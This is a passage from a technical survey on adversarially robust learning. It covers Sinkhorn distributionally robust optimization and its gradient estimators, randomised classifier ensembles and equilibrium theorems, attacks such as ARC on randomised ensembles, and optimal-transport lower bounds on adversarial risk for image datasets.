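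$$\frac{dQ^*}{d\nu}(z)=\frac1n\sum_i\alpha_i\exp\Big(\frac{f(z)-\lambda^*c(z_i,z)}{\lambda^*\tau}\Big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ normalises the cloud from $z_i$. It is continuous whenever $\nu$ is, whereas a Wasserstein worst case needs at most $n+1$ points. In a regression example that Wang and colleagues plot, those few points sit at the peaks of the Sinkhorn density.

They consider the continuous version more plausible, because demand, returns and measurement noise usually follow continuous distributions. Their newsvendor experiment supports this. They drew 10, 30 or 100 past demands from each of three continuous distributions and repeated every setting 200 times. The Sinkhorn model, with distance or squared distance as its cost, gave the best orders on fresh data in every setting. With distance as the cost, the Wasserstein model gives the same order as plain averaging, so it adds no robustness.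 The argument for the continuous version is weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker gains nothing by spreading them out.

### Linear and quadratic losses

For a linear loss $f(z)=\langle a,z\rangle$, half the squared Euclidean distance as the cost and Lebesgue measure as $\nu$, we can solve the dual by hand. The expectation over each Gaussian cloud is

$$\lambda\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim K_i}\big[e^{\langle a,z\rangle/(\lambda\tau)}\big]=\langle a,z_i\rangle+\frac{\|a\|^2}{2\lambda}.$$

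Adding $\lambda\bar\rho$ and minimising over $\lambda$ gives $\lambda^*=\|a\|/\sqrt{2\bar\rho}$ and a worst-case loss of

$$\frac1n\sum_i\langle a,z_i\rangle+\sqrt{2\bar\rho}\,\|a\|.$$

This is the average loss plus a penalty on the norm of the weights. The Wasserstein result has the same form with $\rho$ in place of $\bar\rho$, so for linear losses the entropy term only changes the effective budget. With $a=(3,4)$ and $\bar\rho=0.02$, the penalty is $0.2\times5=1$ and $\lambda^*=25$. The worst distribution shifts each Gaussian cloud by $a/\lambda^*=(0.12,0.16)$ without changing its width.

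Curved losses also respond to the width. For linear regression with squared error and perturbed inputs, Wang and colleagues find the Wasserstein objective, again with $\bar\rho$ for $\rho$, plus the term

$$-\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}\log\Big(1-\frac{2\|\theta\|^2}{\lambda}\Big).$$

When the transport penalty is large, this is close to $\tau\|\theta\|^2$, which is how much random input noise of variance $\tau$ adds to the average squared error.

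### Why the gradient is biased

For other losses, we have to estimate the expectation inside the logarithm from samples. Stochastic gradient descent normally relies on unbiased estimates, which are right on average however few samples they use. The sample average is an unbiased estimate of the expectation, but its logarithm is a biased estimate of the expectation's logarithm. Suppose the exponential is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Its mean is 2, so the correct value is $\log 2 = 0.693$. An estimate from one sample is either $\log 1 = 0$ or $\log 3 = 1.099$, which gives 0.549 on average.

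| Samples in the average | Expected value of the logarithm | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.621 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.659 | 0.034 |

The logarithm is concave, so underestimating the average lowers its logarithm more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The estimated logarithm is therefore too low on average, and doubling the sample size roughly halves this bias.

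The gradient has the same problem. The Gibbs weights in the exact gradient are proportional to $\exp(f_\theta(z)/(\lambda\tau))$ and sum to 1 over the cloud, so a single sample gets a weight of 1 whatever its loss. Training on one sample would then minimise the average loss under noise, with no extra emphasis on damaging inputs.

This difficulty is common to nested estimates, where a nonlinear function is applied to an inner average. Computing the Sinkhorn distance between two known distributions avoids it, because the dual of that problem has gradients that are easy to estimate without bias.

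### Biased stochastic mirror descent

Wang and colleagues allow a small bias in their gradient estimates and control its size. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier, their algorithm repeatedly estimates the gradient and takes a mirror descent step. Mirror descent generalises gradient descent by measuring the size of a step with a distance suited to the allowed parameters. With squared Euclidean distance and no constraints, it is ordinary gradient descent. For portfolio weights, which must be non-negative and add up to 1, they use relative entropy.

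The plain estimator draws one data point and $2^L$ positions from its cloud, then computes the weighted gradient. Getting within $\delta$ of the best objective value requires a bias of about $\delta$, which takes about $1/\delta$ positions per step. The algorithm also needs about $1/\delta^2$ steps, so it draws on the order of $\delta^{-3}$ positions in total.

The multilevel Monte Carlo estimator has the same bias but uses far fewer samples on average. It writes the estimate with $2^L$ samples as the one-sample estimate plus a series of corrections for going from 1 sample to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on. In the example above, the corrections begin $0.549+0.072+0.038+\dots$ Each step computes one randomly chosen term:

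1. Draw a data point $z_i$ and a level $\ell$ from 0 to $L$, with probability $p_\ell$ proportional to $2^{-\ell}$.
2. Draw $2^\ell$ positions from the cloud $K_i$.
3. Compute the weighted gradient from all the positions. If $\ell>0$, also compute it from each half separately, and subtract the average of the two.
4. Divide the result by $p_\ell$ and take a mirror descent step.

Dividing by the probability makes the average over levels equal to the full sum. The full batch and its halves share the same samples, so their difference is small when the batch is large, which prevents the large fluctuations that this division would normally produce at the rare high levels. With $L=7$, the plain estimator uses 128 positions per step and the multilevel one about 4 on average. The total falls to order $\delta^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches ordinary non-robust training with a convex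 loss. For $\delta=0.01$, the total is roughly 100 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither estimator's total depends on the number of data points.

An outer search then finds the multiplier $\lambda$. It estimates the objective at two values that divide an interval into thirds, discards the outer third next to the worse value, and repeats. Wang and colleagues avoid updating $\lambda$ by gradient descent because the gradient estimates become unstable when $\lambda$ is small. They also note that one can skip the search and tune $\lambda$ directly, as they do in their image experiments.

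These orders of magnitude omit constants that can be enormous at low temperatures. Suppose the loss is 1 on a millionth of the cloud and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda\tau=0.05$. The smoothed loss is $0.05\log(1+10^{-6}e^{20})\approx0.31$, but a batch of 128 positions misses the high-loss region more than 99.98% of the time and gives an estimate of zero. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) instead steers samples towards high losses. A later section covers such methods.

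### What neural networks break

The convergence theorem has three assumptions about the loss:

- It is convex in the parameters $\theta$.
- It lies between 0 and some bound $B$.
- It changes at a limited rate as $\theta$ changes.

None of them restricts how the loss varies with the input. That is the main advantage over Wasserstein methods, which need a tractable maximum over inputs.

Neural networks violate the convexity assumption. Cross-entropy is also generally unbounded over Gaussian clouds, although clipping the loss or restricting the inputs and weights can bound it. In their image experiments, Wang and colleagues preserved convexity by training only a linear classifier on features from a fixed, pretrained network.

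Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, drop the convexity assumption and fix the price. They remove the outer logarithm with an extra variable $s$ for each data point. Writing $G(z)=f(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)$,

$$\lambda\tau\log\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{G(z)/(\lambda\tau)}\big]=\min_s\Big\{s+\lambda\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{(G(z)-s)/(\lambda\tau)}\big]-\lambda\tau\Big\}.$$

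For a fixed $s$, the right side is a plain expectation, so its gradient estimates are unbiased. An inner loop finds an approximate $s$, and an outer loop updates the network. They prove that the outer loop needs on the order of $\delta^{-4}$ gradient evaluations to reach a point where the gradient is no larger than $\delta$, though this point need not be near the global minimum. That count excludes the samples used to find $s$, and the theorem requires inner batches whose size also grows like $\delta^{-4}$.

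Their proof assumes that the function inside the expectation has a gradient that changes at a limited rate. An exponential violates this assumption unless its argument is bounded above, yet they present the method as suitable for unbounded losses. The assumption does hold for the $\chi^2$-divergence, which their generalised Sinkhorn distance allows in place of relative entropy.

### Entropy in the objective as well as the budget

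Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2022), in *Regularization for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, allow one convex regulariser in the attacker's objective and another in the budget. With relative entropy in both, weighted by $\tau_1$ in the objective and $\tau_2$ in the budget, the dual is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac{\tau_1+\lambda\tau_2}{n}\sum_i\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu_i}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{f(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)}{\tau_1+\lambda\tau_2}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

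Each data point may have its own reference measure $\nu_i$. Setting $\tau_1=0$ and using one $\nu$ for all the points gives Sinkhorn DRO. A positive $\tau_1$ keeps the effective temperature from falling to zero when the dual multiplier is small, where the Sinkhorn dual loses its smoothing. The theorem for this more general problem is narrower than that of Wang and colleagues, since it assumes continuous losses and a bounded data space.

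They also bound how far the regularised worst case can fall below the Wasserstein one. For Lipschitz losses and costs and reference measures concentrated near the data, the gap is at most of order

$$d\,t\log\frac1t,\qquad t=\tau_1+\bar\lambda\tau_2,$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the data and $\bar\lambda$ is an upper limit on the best price. The proof takes the exact attack and spreads each destination over a small ball of radius $\Delta$. The loss falls by an amount proportional to $\Delta$, and the entropy charge is about $t\,d\log(1/\Delta)$, because such a ball holds a fraction of the reference measure that shrinks like $\Delta^d$. Choosing $\Delta$ to balance the two gives the bound.

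Ignoring constants, this expression is about 21 for a CIFAR-10 image at $t=10^{-3}$ and 0.04 at $t=10^{-6}$. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee is vacuous at the higher temperature.

### Keeping the hard limit on each input

Neither design covers the pointwise attacker, whose transport cost is infinite beyond the radius $r$. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) keeps the limit on the radius and penalises the attacker for departing from the uniform distribution on each ball. With relative entropy as the penalty, the training objective is the smoothed adversarial risk of the previous section. It has no budget or multiplier to search for, and the multilevel estimator applies with uniform draws instead of Gaussian ones. The convex case again needs on the order of $\delta^{-2}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. For bounded, nonconvex losses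 that are smooth in the parameters, on the order of $\delta^{-4}$ samples are enough to reach a nearly stationary point.

Other divergences give different attack distributions. A quadratic penalty makes the attack density proportional to how far the loss exceeds a threshold, so attacks with losses below the threshold get zero probability. For the three attacks with losses 1.0, 0.9 and 0, a quadratic penalty of weight 0.1 gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Wang and colleagues recommend the entropic and quadratic versions. The quadratic version is more numerically stable at low weights but requires searching for the threshold.

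When $r$ and $\tau$ are both small, the method amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Inside a small ball the loss is nearly linear, so moving by $rb$, with $b$ in the unit ball, changes it by about $r\langle\nabla f,b\rangle$. For relative entropy, the average penalty depends on the ratio of $r$ to $\tau$:

| Ratio $r/\tau$ | Penalty at each data point |
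|---|---|
| Tends to infinity | $r\,\Vert\nabla f\Vert_*$ |
| Tends to a constant $C$ | $\frac{r}{C}\log\mathbb{E}_b\big[e^{C\langle\nabla f,b\rangle}\big]$ |
| Tends to zero | $\frac{r^2}{2\tau}\mathrm{Var}_b\big(\langle\nabla f,b\rangle\big)$ |

Here $b$ is uniform on the unit ball, and $\|\nabla f\|_*$ is the largest value of $\langle\nabla f,b\rangle$ over that ball. The top row is the penalty that unregularised adversarial training gives for small $r$. The penalty in the bottom row measures how much the loss varies in random directions, and this variation is much smaller than the rise in the loss in the worst direction.

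For a single pixel with a gradient of 1 and $r=0.1$, the hard limit gives a penalty of 0.1. The entropic penalty is 0.095 at $\tau=0.001$, 0.070 at $\tau=0.01$ and 0.016 at $\tau=0.1$. Wang and colleagues set $\tau=2r$ in their image experiments. At that ratio, the entropic penalty for a one-pixel gradient of 1 is only about 8% of the hard-limit penalty, though the percentage is higher for steeper gradients.

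## Why would an attacker randomise, and which attack hurts every classifier?

An attacker who knows the classifier gains nothing by randomising, because moving each input to one worst position is enough. If the order of moves is reversed, the attacker commits to a perturbed data distribution and the defender picks a classifier after seeing it. Meunier and colleagues use an example with three locations to show why this attacker should randomise.

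Half of the data sits at 0 with the label "minus". The other half has the label "plus" and is split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. The defender has two linear classifiers. The left classifier predicts "plus" below −1/2, and the right classifier predicts "plus" above 1/2. Without an attack, each classifier mislabels only the "plus" data on the opposite side, so its risk is 1/4.

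Under attack, each classifier gets every point wrong. Against the left classifier, the attacker moves the minus point to −1, where the classifier predicts "plus", and moves the plus point from −1 to 0, where it predicts "minus". The classifier already misclassified the plus point at +1, so its adversarial risk is 1. The same argument applies to the right classifier.

Now suppose the defender tosses a coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. The attacker knows about the coin but not how it will land. Moving the plus points to 0 still works, because both classifiers predict "minus" there. But the attacker can move the minus point either to −1, which fools the left classifier, or to +1, which fools the right one, and neither position fools both. The adversarial risk is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$.

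The table gives the error for each pair of choices when the plus points move to 0:

| Destination of the minus point | Left classifier | Right classifier | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| +1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| −1 or +1 with equal probability | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

An attacker who commits to −1 or to +1 lets the defender choose a classifier whose error is 1/2. Tossing a fair coin between the two destinations guarantees the attacker an error of 3/4. If the defender uses an even mixture of classifiers, the attacker cannot push the error above 3/4, so the two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium.

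The figure of 3/4 depends on which classifiers the defender may use. A linear classifier with a slope of zero can always predict "minus", and it is then wrong on exactly half of the data, whatever the attacker does. If the defender may use this classifier, it has no reason to mix the other two.

The attack in the bottom row also does badly against a richer set of classifiers, because it makes the two classes swap places. A classifier that predicts "plus" at 0 and "minus" at −1 and +1 then makes no errors. To hurt every classifier, the attacker should move the plus points to 0 and leave the minus point there. Both labels then have equal mass at 0, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

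### The equilibrium theorem

Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over classifiers. Its adversarial risk is

$$R_r(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le r}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(\theta;x',y)\big]\Big].$$

The maximum is outside the average over classifiers because the attacker has to choose $x'$ before the defender draws $\theta$. Without an attacker ($r=0$), the risk of a mixture is the average of its members' risks, so the mixture cannot have lower risk than its best member.

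Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of moves makes no difference when both sides may randomise:

$$\inf_\mu\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_r(P)}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]=\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_r(P)}\inf_\mu\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

The defender commits first on the left side, and the attacker commits first on the right. The right side can never be larger, because the player who moves second has more information. The theorem shows that the two sides are equal. If neither player may randomise, the gap can be large. In the example with two classifiers, the error is 1 if the defender commits first and 1/2 if the attacker does.

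The proof uses a minimax theorem of Ky Fan, which needs three facts:

- The expected loss is linear in $\mu$ as well as in $Q$.
- The set $\mathcal A_r(P)$ is convex and weakly compact, as an earlier section explained.
- For each $\mu$, the expected loss is upper semicontinuous in $Q$. This follows from the assumption that the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input.

Fan's theorem then justifies swapping the minimum and maximum. It doesn't require compactness on the defender's side or a loss that is convex in $\theta$, so it covers neural networks. The equilibrium of Shafiee and colleagues, described earlier, did require a convex loss. Here, randomising over networks provides the convexity, because the set of distributions over networks is convex even though averaging two networks' weights may produce a useless network.

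A best attack always exists, but there may be no best mixture of classifiers. For any $\delta>0$, some mixture comes within $\delta$ of the best possible value, and together with a best attack it forms an approximate equilibrium. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifiers is finite, or if it is compact and the loss is also lower semicontinuous in $\theta$.

### Mixing a fixed set of classifiers

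Suppose the defender has $L$ trained classifiers and only has to choose their probabilities $w_1,\dots,w_L$. The adversarial risk is convex in $w$, because it is an average of maxima of linear functions. Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms for minimising it. One assumes access to an oracle, a procedure that finds near-optimal attacks:

1. Start with equal probabilities.
2. Ask the oracle for the attack on each example that maximises the weighted loss $\sum_kw_k\ell(\theta_k;x',y)$.
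3. Compute each classifier's average loss $g_k$ on the attacked examples.
4. Replace $w$ with $w-\eta g$, project it back onto the set of probability vectors, and return to step 2.

If the three-location example instead starts from $w=(0.8,0.2)$, the best attack sends the minus point to −1, which gives average losses of $(1,\tfrac12)$. With a step size of $\eta=0.2$, the update gives $(0.6,0.1)$, and the projection adds 0.15 to each entry so that the new probabilities, $(0.75,0.25)$, sum to 1. The mixture becomes even after five more rounds.

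If the loss is at most $M$ and the oracle's attacks give every classifier's average loss to within $\delta$, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within $2\delta+2M\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimum. With three classifiers ($L=3$) and the zero-one loss, reducing the second term to 0.01 takes 120,000 rounds. The oracle is a more serious obstacle, because finding the worst attack is NP-hard in general. Perdomo and Singer's *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had earlier shown how to find exact attacks on a set of linear classifiers by convex optimisation.

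The other algorithm replaces the oracle with the entropic relaxation. It draws $m$ candidate attacks $u_{i1},\dots,u_{im}$ around each example from the reference measure and minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tau\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\exp\Big(\frac1\tau\sum_{k=1}^Lw_k\,\ell(\theta_k;u_{ij})\Big)\Big).$$

This function is convex and smooth in $w$. The classifiers and candidates stay fixed, so one table of losses is enough for the whole optimisation. Accelerated gradient descent then converges at a rate of $1/T^2$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for the oracle method. (A later section covers the error from smoothing and sampling.)

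The smoothing matters near the optimum. With the hard maximum, the minus point's loss in the example is $\max(w_1,1-w_1)$, which has a slope of 1 just to the right of $w_1=\tfrac12$, so a fixed step size keeps overshooting. With $\tau=0.1$ and equal reference weights on −1, 0 and +1, the slope is 0.46 at $w_1=0.55$ and falls smoothly to zero at 0.5, so the steps shrink as they approach the best mixture.

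Meunier and colleagues tested both algorithms on a noisy version of the example in two dimensions. They generated 1,000 training points and ten random linear classifiers. To simulate the attacker, they took the worst of 1,000 random positions around each point. Both algorithms converged, and the relaxed solution approached the oracle solution as the temperature fell. The best mixture beat the best single classifier once the attack radius exceeded 2. However, they kept only classifiers with a training error below 0.4, which excluded the constant classifiers, whose error is about 0.5 under any attack.

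For CIFAR-10, the networks and their probabilities in the mixture were trained together. Most steps attack the current mixture and update one randomly chosen network on the attacked images, and occasional steps update the probabilities. With one network, this is ordinary adversarial training. Under attacks of $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, mixtures of ResNet-18 networks were more than one percentage point more accurate than a single network, and they were no less accurate on clean images. Training two, three and four networks took about 4, 8 and 12 times as long as training one.

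That is a small gain for the cost. They reported the better of two runs, chose the stopping point by its robustness on the test images, and acknowledged that the expense made precise conclusions difficult. The comparison also leaves open whether a single larger network would have made better use of the extra computation. (The next section covers a method that searches for an equilibrium with noisy gradient steps.)

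### Do randomised ensembles resist strong attacks?

Earlier results had looked more impressive. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, trained a second network on adversarial examples made for the first and chose between the two at random. This mixture reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) traced this kind of gain to the attack. Adaptive PGD increases the average loss of the ensemble's members, and for linear classifiers its direction is a weighted average of the directions that fool each one. It therefore attacks an averaged classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

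Suppose two classifiers have perpendicular decision boundaries, each at a distance of 0.8 from the input, and the attacker may move the input by 1. Moving straight towards either boundary crosses it and fools the ensemble half the time. The average of these two directions is the diagonal, but a diagonal move of length 1 covers only 0.71 towards each boundary, so it fools neither classifier. If the scores rise by 1 per unit of distance, more gradient steps do not help, because the diagonal move maximises the average cross-entropy without reducing accuracy. The average cross-entropy is 0.65 after the diagonal move and 0.58 after a direct one.

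Their own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers from the most to the least probable. For each one, it changes the current perturbation just enough to fool that classifier too, and keeps the change if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. They proved that ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, provided the classifiers are linear, have two classes and all classify the input correctly. For neural networks, ARC repeats the procedure with linear approximations.

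They retrained ensembles by Pinot and colleagues' method and compared them with a single adversarially trained network. The table gives accuracy (%) under $\ell_\infty$ attacks:

| Dataset and radius | Single network, PGD | Ensemble, adaptive PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
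| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

The ensemble did worse than the single network in every row, and in all the tests with $\ell_2$ attacks and with four other architectures. Among the probabilities tested, the best choice under ARC was to use the adversarially trained network every time. Restarting adaptive PGD ten times did not make up for its flaw.

These results do not contradict the equilibrium theorem. A single classifier is a special case of a mixture, so the best mixture is never worse than the best single network. One particular training method failed because its second network learned to resist attacks on the first network but not on itself. Meunier and colleagues address this problem by attacking the whole mixture during training, and the main ARC experiments did not test their mixtures. However, they measured their gain with adapted PGD attacks, so a stronger attack could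 plausibly remove one percentage point.

An equilibrium computed from a payoff table has a similar weakness, since it protects only against the attacks in the table and an attacker may invent another. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) measured how well a set of attacks worked against a set of defences and found the equilibrium by linear programming. Attacks made for one defence fooled the others only 21.62% of the time on average, which favours mixing defences. They report robustness gains of 37.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.65% on Tiny ImageNet over every individual defence they tested.

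Randomisation also loses much of its value if the attacker can retry. An input that fools a randomised classifier half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The adversarial risk above is defined for a single attempt.

### When one classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact formula for what mixing gains. For each example, take the total probability of the classifiers that some allowed attack can fool. Then subtract the largest total probability of classifiers that one attack can fool simultaneously. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins by guessing the other's choice. Under the zero-one loss,

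$$R_r(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[R_r(\theta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\text{gap}(x,y)\big].$$

In the three-location example, the average adversarial risk is 1. The minus point has a gap of $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, and the plus points have no gap because one move fools both classifiers. The expected gap is therefore 1/4, and subtracting it from 1 gives 3/4 again.

The gap can be as large as 1. This happens when one example lies at the centre of a circle of radius $r$ and the mixture is uniform over all linear classifiers whose boundaries touch the circle. The attacker can fool any one of them, but each requires moving the example to a different point, so each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1 while the mixture has a risk of 0. Classifiers with parallel boundaries give no gap. A mixture beats the best single classifier only if its expected gap exceeds the difference in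 risk between its average member and the best one. Adding weak networks for variety can therefore backfire, as it did in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests. Their follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), derives upper and lower bounds on an ensemble's risk from the same patterns of shared vulnerability.

With two classes, however, a deterministic classifier can always match a randomised one. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier predicts "plus", and let $h^\alpha$ be the classifier that predicts "plus" exactly when $h(x)>\alpha$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that

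$$R_r(h)\ge\int_0^1R_r(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha\ge\inf_\alpha R_r(h^\alpha).$$

The proof works because the regions where these threshold classifiers predict "plus" are nested. To attack a minus example, the attacker moves it to the allowed position with the highest $h$. This fools every threshold classifier that any allowed move could fool, so there is no matching penny gap between them. Randomising over the thresholds is therefore no better than using the best one.

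The even mixture in the three-location example predicts "plus" with probability 1/2 at −1 and +1, and with probability 0 at 0. A threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier that is perfect on clean data and always wrong under attack. A threshold of 1/2 or more gives the constant "minus" classifier, whose risk is 1/2. The average risk over thresholds is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$, so the constant classifier beats the mixture.

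Mixing can still help if the threshold classifiers lie outside the set available to the defender. For example, a thresholded mixture of linear classifiers is a weighted vote, which usually isn't linear. The vote must also run every member on every input, whereas a randomised ensemble runs only one. Mixing finitely many two-class classifiers has no advantage if the regions where the available classifiers predict "plus" are closed under union and intersection, as they are for the set of all measurable classifiers.

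The result fails with three or more classes. Suppose each of three classes has a single point with probability 1/3, the points form a triangle with sides of length 1, and $r=0.55$. The attacker can move any two points to their midpoint, but no position is within $r$ of all three.

| Who commits first | Error with the best reply |
|---|---|
| Defender, with one deterministic classifier | 2/3 |
| Defender, with a randomised classifier | 1/2 |
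| Attacker, with a randomised attack | 1/2 |
| Attacker, with one destination per point | 1/3 |

A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, because it must give a single label at each place where two points can meet. A randomised classifier can give both labels probability 1/2 there. The attacker splits each point's mass equally between its two meeting places, so two classes arrive at each place in equal amounts. Without splitting the mass, the attacker can bring only one pair of points together. In this example, both sides need to randomise, even though the defender may use any classifier.

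In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) identify three conditions that the arrangement of the data must meet for randomisation to help. They also construct several distributions where randomisation substantially reduces the lowest possible risk.

### The attack as transport between two classes

When the attacker moves first and the defender can use any classifier, the attacker's best move solves a transport problem between the classes. For a fixed distribution, the best classifier predicts the most common label at each location. With two classes, its error at a location is the smaller of the two classes' probability masses there, so the attacker tries to make the classes overlap as much as possible.

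A minus point and a plus point can meet if they are at most $2r$ apart, because each can move halfway. The lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve is thus the largest mass that the attacker can pair up between the classes over distances of at most $2r$. If both classes have probability 1/2, this is

$$\min_hR_r(h)=\frac12\Big(1-\min_\pi\Pr_\pi\big[d(x_-,x_+)>2r\big]\Big),$$

where $\pi$ runs over the transport plans from the distribution of minus inputs $x_-$ to that of plus inputs $x_+$. The transport cost is 0 for a pair that can meet and 1 for a pair that cannot. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal in 2019, and Pydi and Jog in 2020, derived lower bounds of this kind.

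For finite data, a graph shows why some classifier reaches the bound. In this graph, a line joins each minus point to every plus point it can meet. A classifier can resist all attacks on a set of points if no line joins two of them, so the defender needs to give up at least one end of every line. Because the graph has two sides, König's theorem says that the smallest number of points the defender can give up equals the number of pairs in the largest pairing. The triangle is the simplest graph where this equality fails.

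In the three-location example with $r=0.6$, the plus points can no longer reach 0, but each can still meet the minus point halfway. The attacker can send half of the minus mass to −0.5 and half to +0.5, which pairs all the plus mass with minus mass and forces an error of 1/2. An attacker who doesn't split the minus mass can force an error of only 1/4.

### Computing the bound for many classes

With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to move several points with different labels to the same place. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim showed that the attacker then solves a generalised barycentre problem. A barycentre is a distribution that is close to several others, and here each class must fit inside it after its points move at most $r$. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) independently derived an equivalent problem by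 recording which points conflict.

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, turn it into a linear program. Call a set of data points with different labels a group if some position is within $r$ of all of them. Every single point is also a group. The attacker chooses how much mass $q_G$ from each member of group $G$ to send to the group's meeting place:

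$$\min_{q\ge0}\sum_Gq_G\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{G\ni z}q_G=m_z\ \text{ for every data point }z,$$

where $m_z$ is the probability of point $z$. A classifier can be right about only one label at each meeting place, so it gets at most $\sum_Gq_G$ of the data right. The lowest adversarial risk is 1 minus the minimum. For the triangle, the solution sends 1/6 from each member to each of the three pairs. The minimum is 1/2, and so is the risk.

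The dual program describes the defender, who assigns each point a probability $p_z$ of correct classification under attack and maximises $\sum_zm_zp_z$, subject to the probabilities in any group adding up to at most 1. In the triangle, every $p_z$ is 1/2.

The difficulty is the number of groups. With $K$ classes of $n$ points each, there can be about $n^K$ groups containing every class. García Trillos and colleagues therefore exclude groups with more than $L$ members. This restricts the attacker, so it can only lower the computed risk, which remains a valid lower bound. The amount lost is at most

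$$\sum_{k>L}\Big(\frac kL-1\Big)\,(\text{total }q_G\text{ on groups of size }k\text{ in the full solution}).$$

If the radius in the triangle example rises to 0.58, all three points can meet and the true risk is 2/3. Allowing only pairs to meet gives a risk of 1/2. The difference is 1/6, which equals the maximum loss given by the formula, $(\tfrac32-1)\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$.

They also solve the problem by Sinkhorn scaling. Unlike an attack on a known classifier, this problem needs repeated scaling, because the classes have to meet one another and their constraints interact. With an entropy term of weight $\tau$, the mass on each group takes the form

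$$q_G=\exp\Big(\frac1\tau\Big(\sum_{z\in G}g_z-1\Big)\Big),$$

with one multiplier $g_z$ for each data point. Each step finds the class whose total masses are farthest from their required values, in relative entropy, and rescales that class to correct them. A final rounding step removes any excess and assigns missing mass to single-point groups. The rounded solution satisfies all the constraints, so its total is at least the true minimum, and the risk it gives is again a valid lower bound.

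García Trillos and colleagues tested both methods on 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances. The table gives their worst-case estimates of how the computation grows, ignoring constants and, for Sinkhorn scaling, logarithms:

| Method | All groups | Groups of at most three |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | $100^{30}$ | $100^9$ |
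| Sinkhorn scaling | $100^{10}$ | $100^3$ |

The actual amount of computation is far lower when the radius is small, because few images can meet. It rises steeply once larger groups become possible, and the researchers had to stop some of the linear programs early. Sinkhorn scaling remained feasible at those radii. Its risk values were always lower than the exact ones, though close to them at a suitable temperature. The researchers typically used $\tau=0.01$ because lower values caused numerical problems.

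Leaving out the larger groups made little difference at moderate radii. On both datasets, limiting groups to two members gave almost the same risk as limiting them to three, as long as the risk was below 30%. In a smaller test with four classes of 50 images, where the full problem could be solved, pairs alone nearly always gave the same answer for risks up to 30%. The paper proposes the bound as a quick guide to choosing $r$ before training, and suggests that the radius is probably too large if even the best possible classifier would have an adversarial risk of 20%.

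A low computed bound is less informative because it describes the sample, not the population. A classifier that can be any function can fit 1,000 images, so the bound from a sample is on average no higher than the lowest risk on the true distribution, and may be much lower. More images fill the space between the classes and create more conflicts. The bound also does not account for whether a network could learn the optimal classifier.

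In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) prove a central limit theorem showing that, under suitable conditions, the estimate's sample-to-sample fluctuations around its average approach a normal distribution. This does not correct the downward bias, because that average can lie below the true risk. Their other central limit theorem is centred on the true value but applies to a smoothed version of the risk.

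## How are samples drawn from the regularised attacker's distribution?

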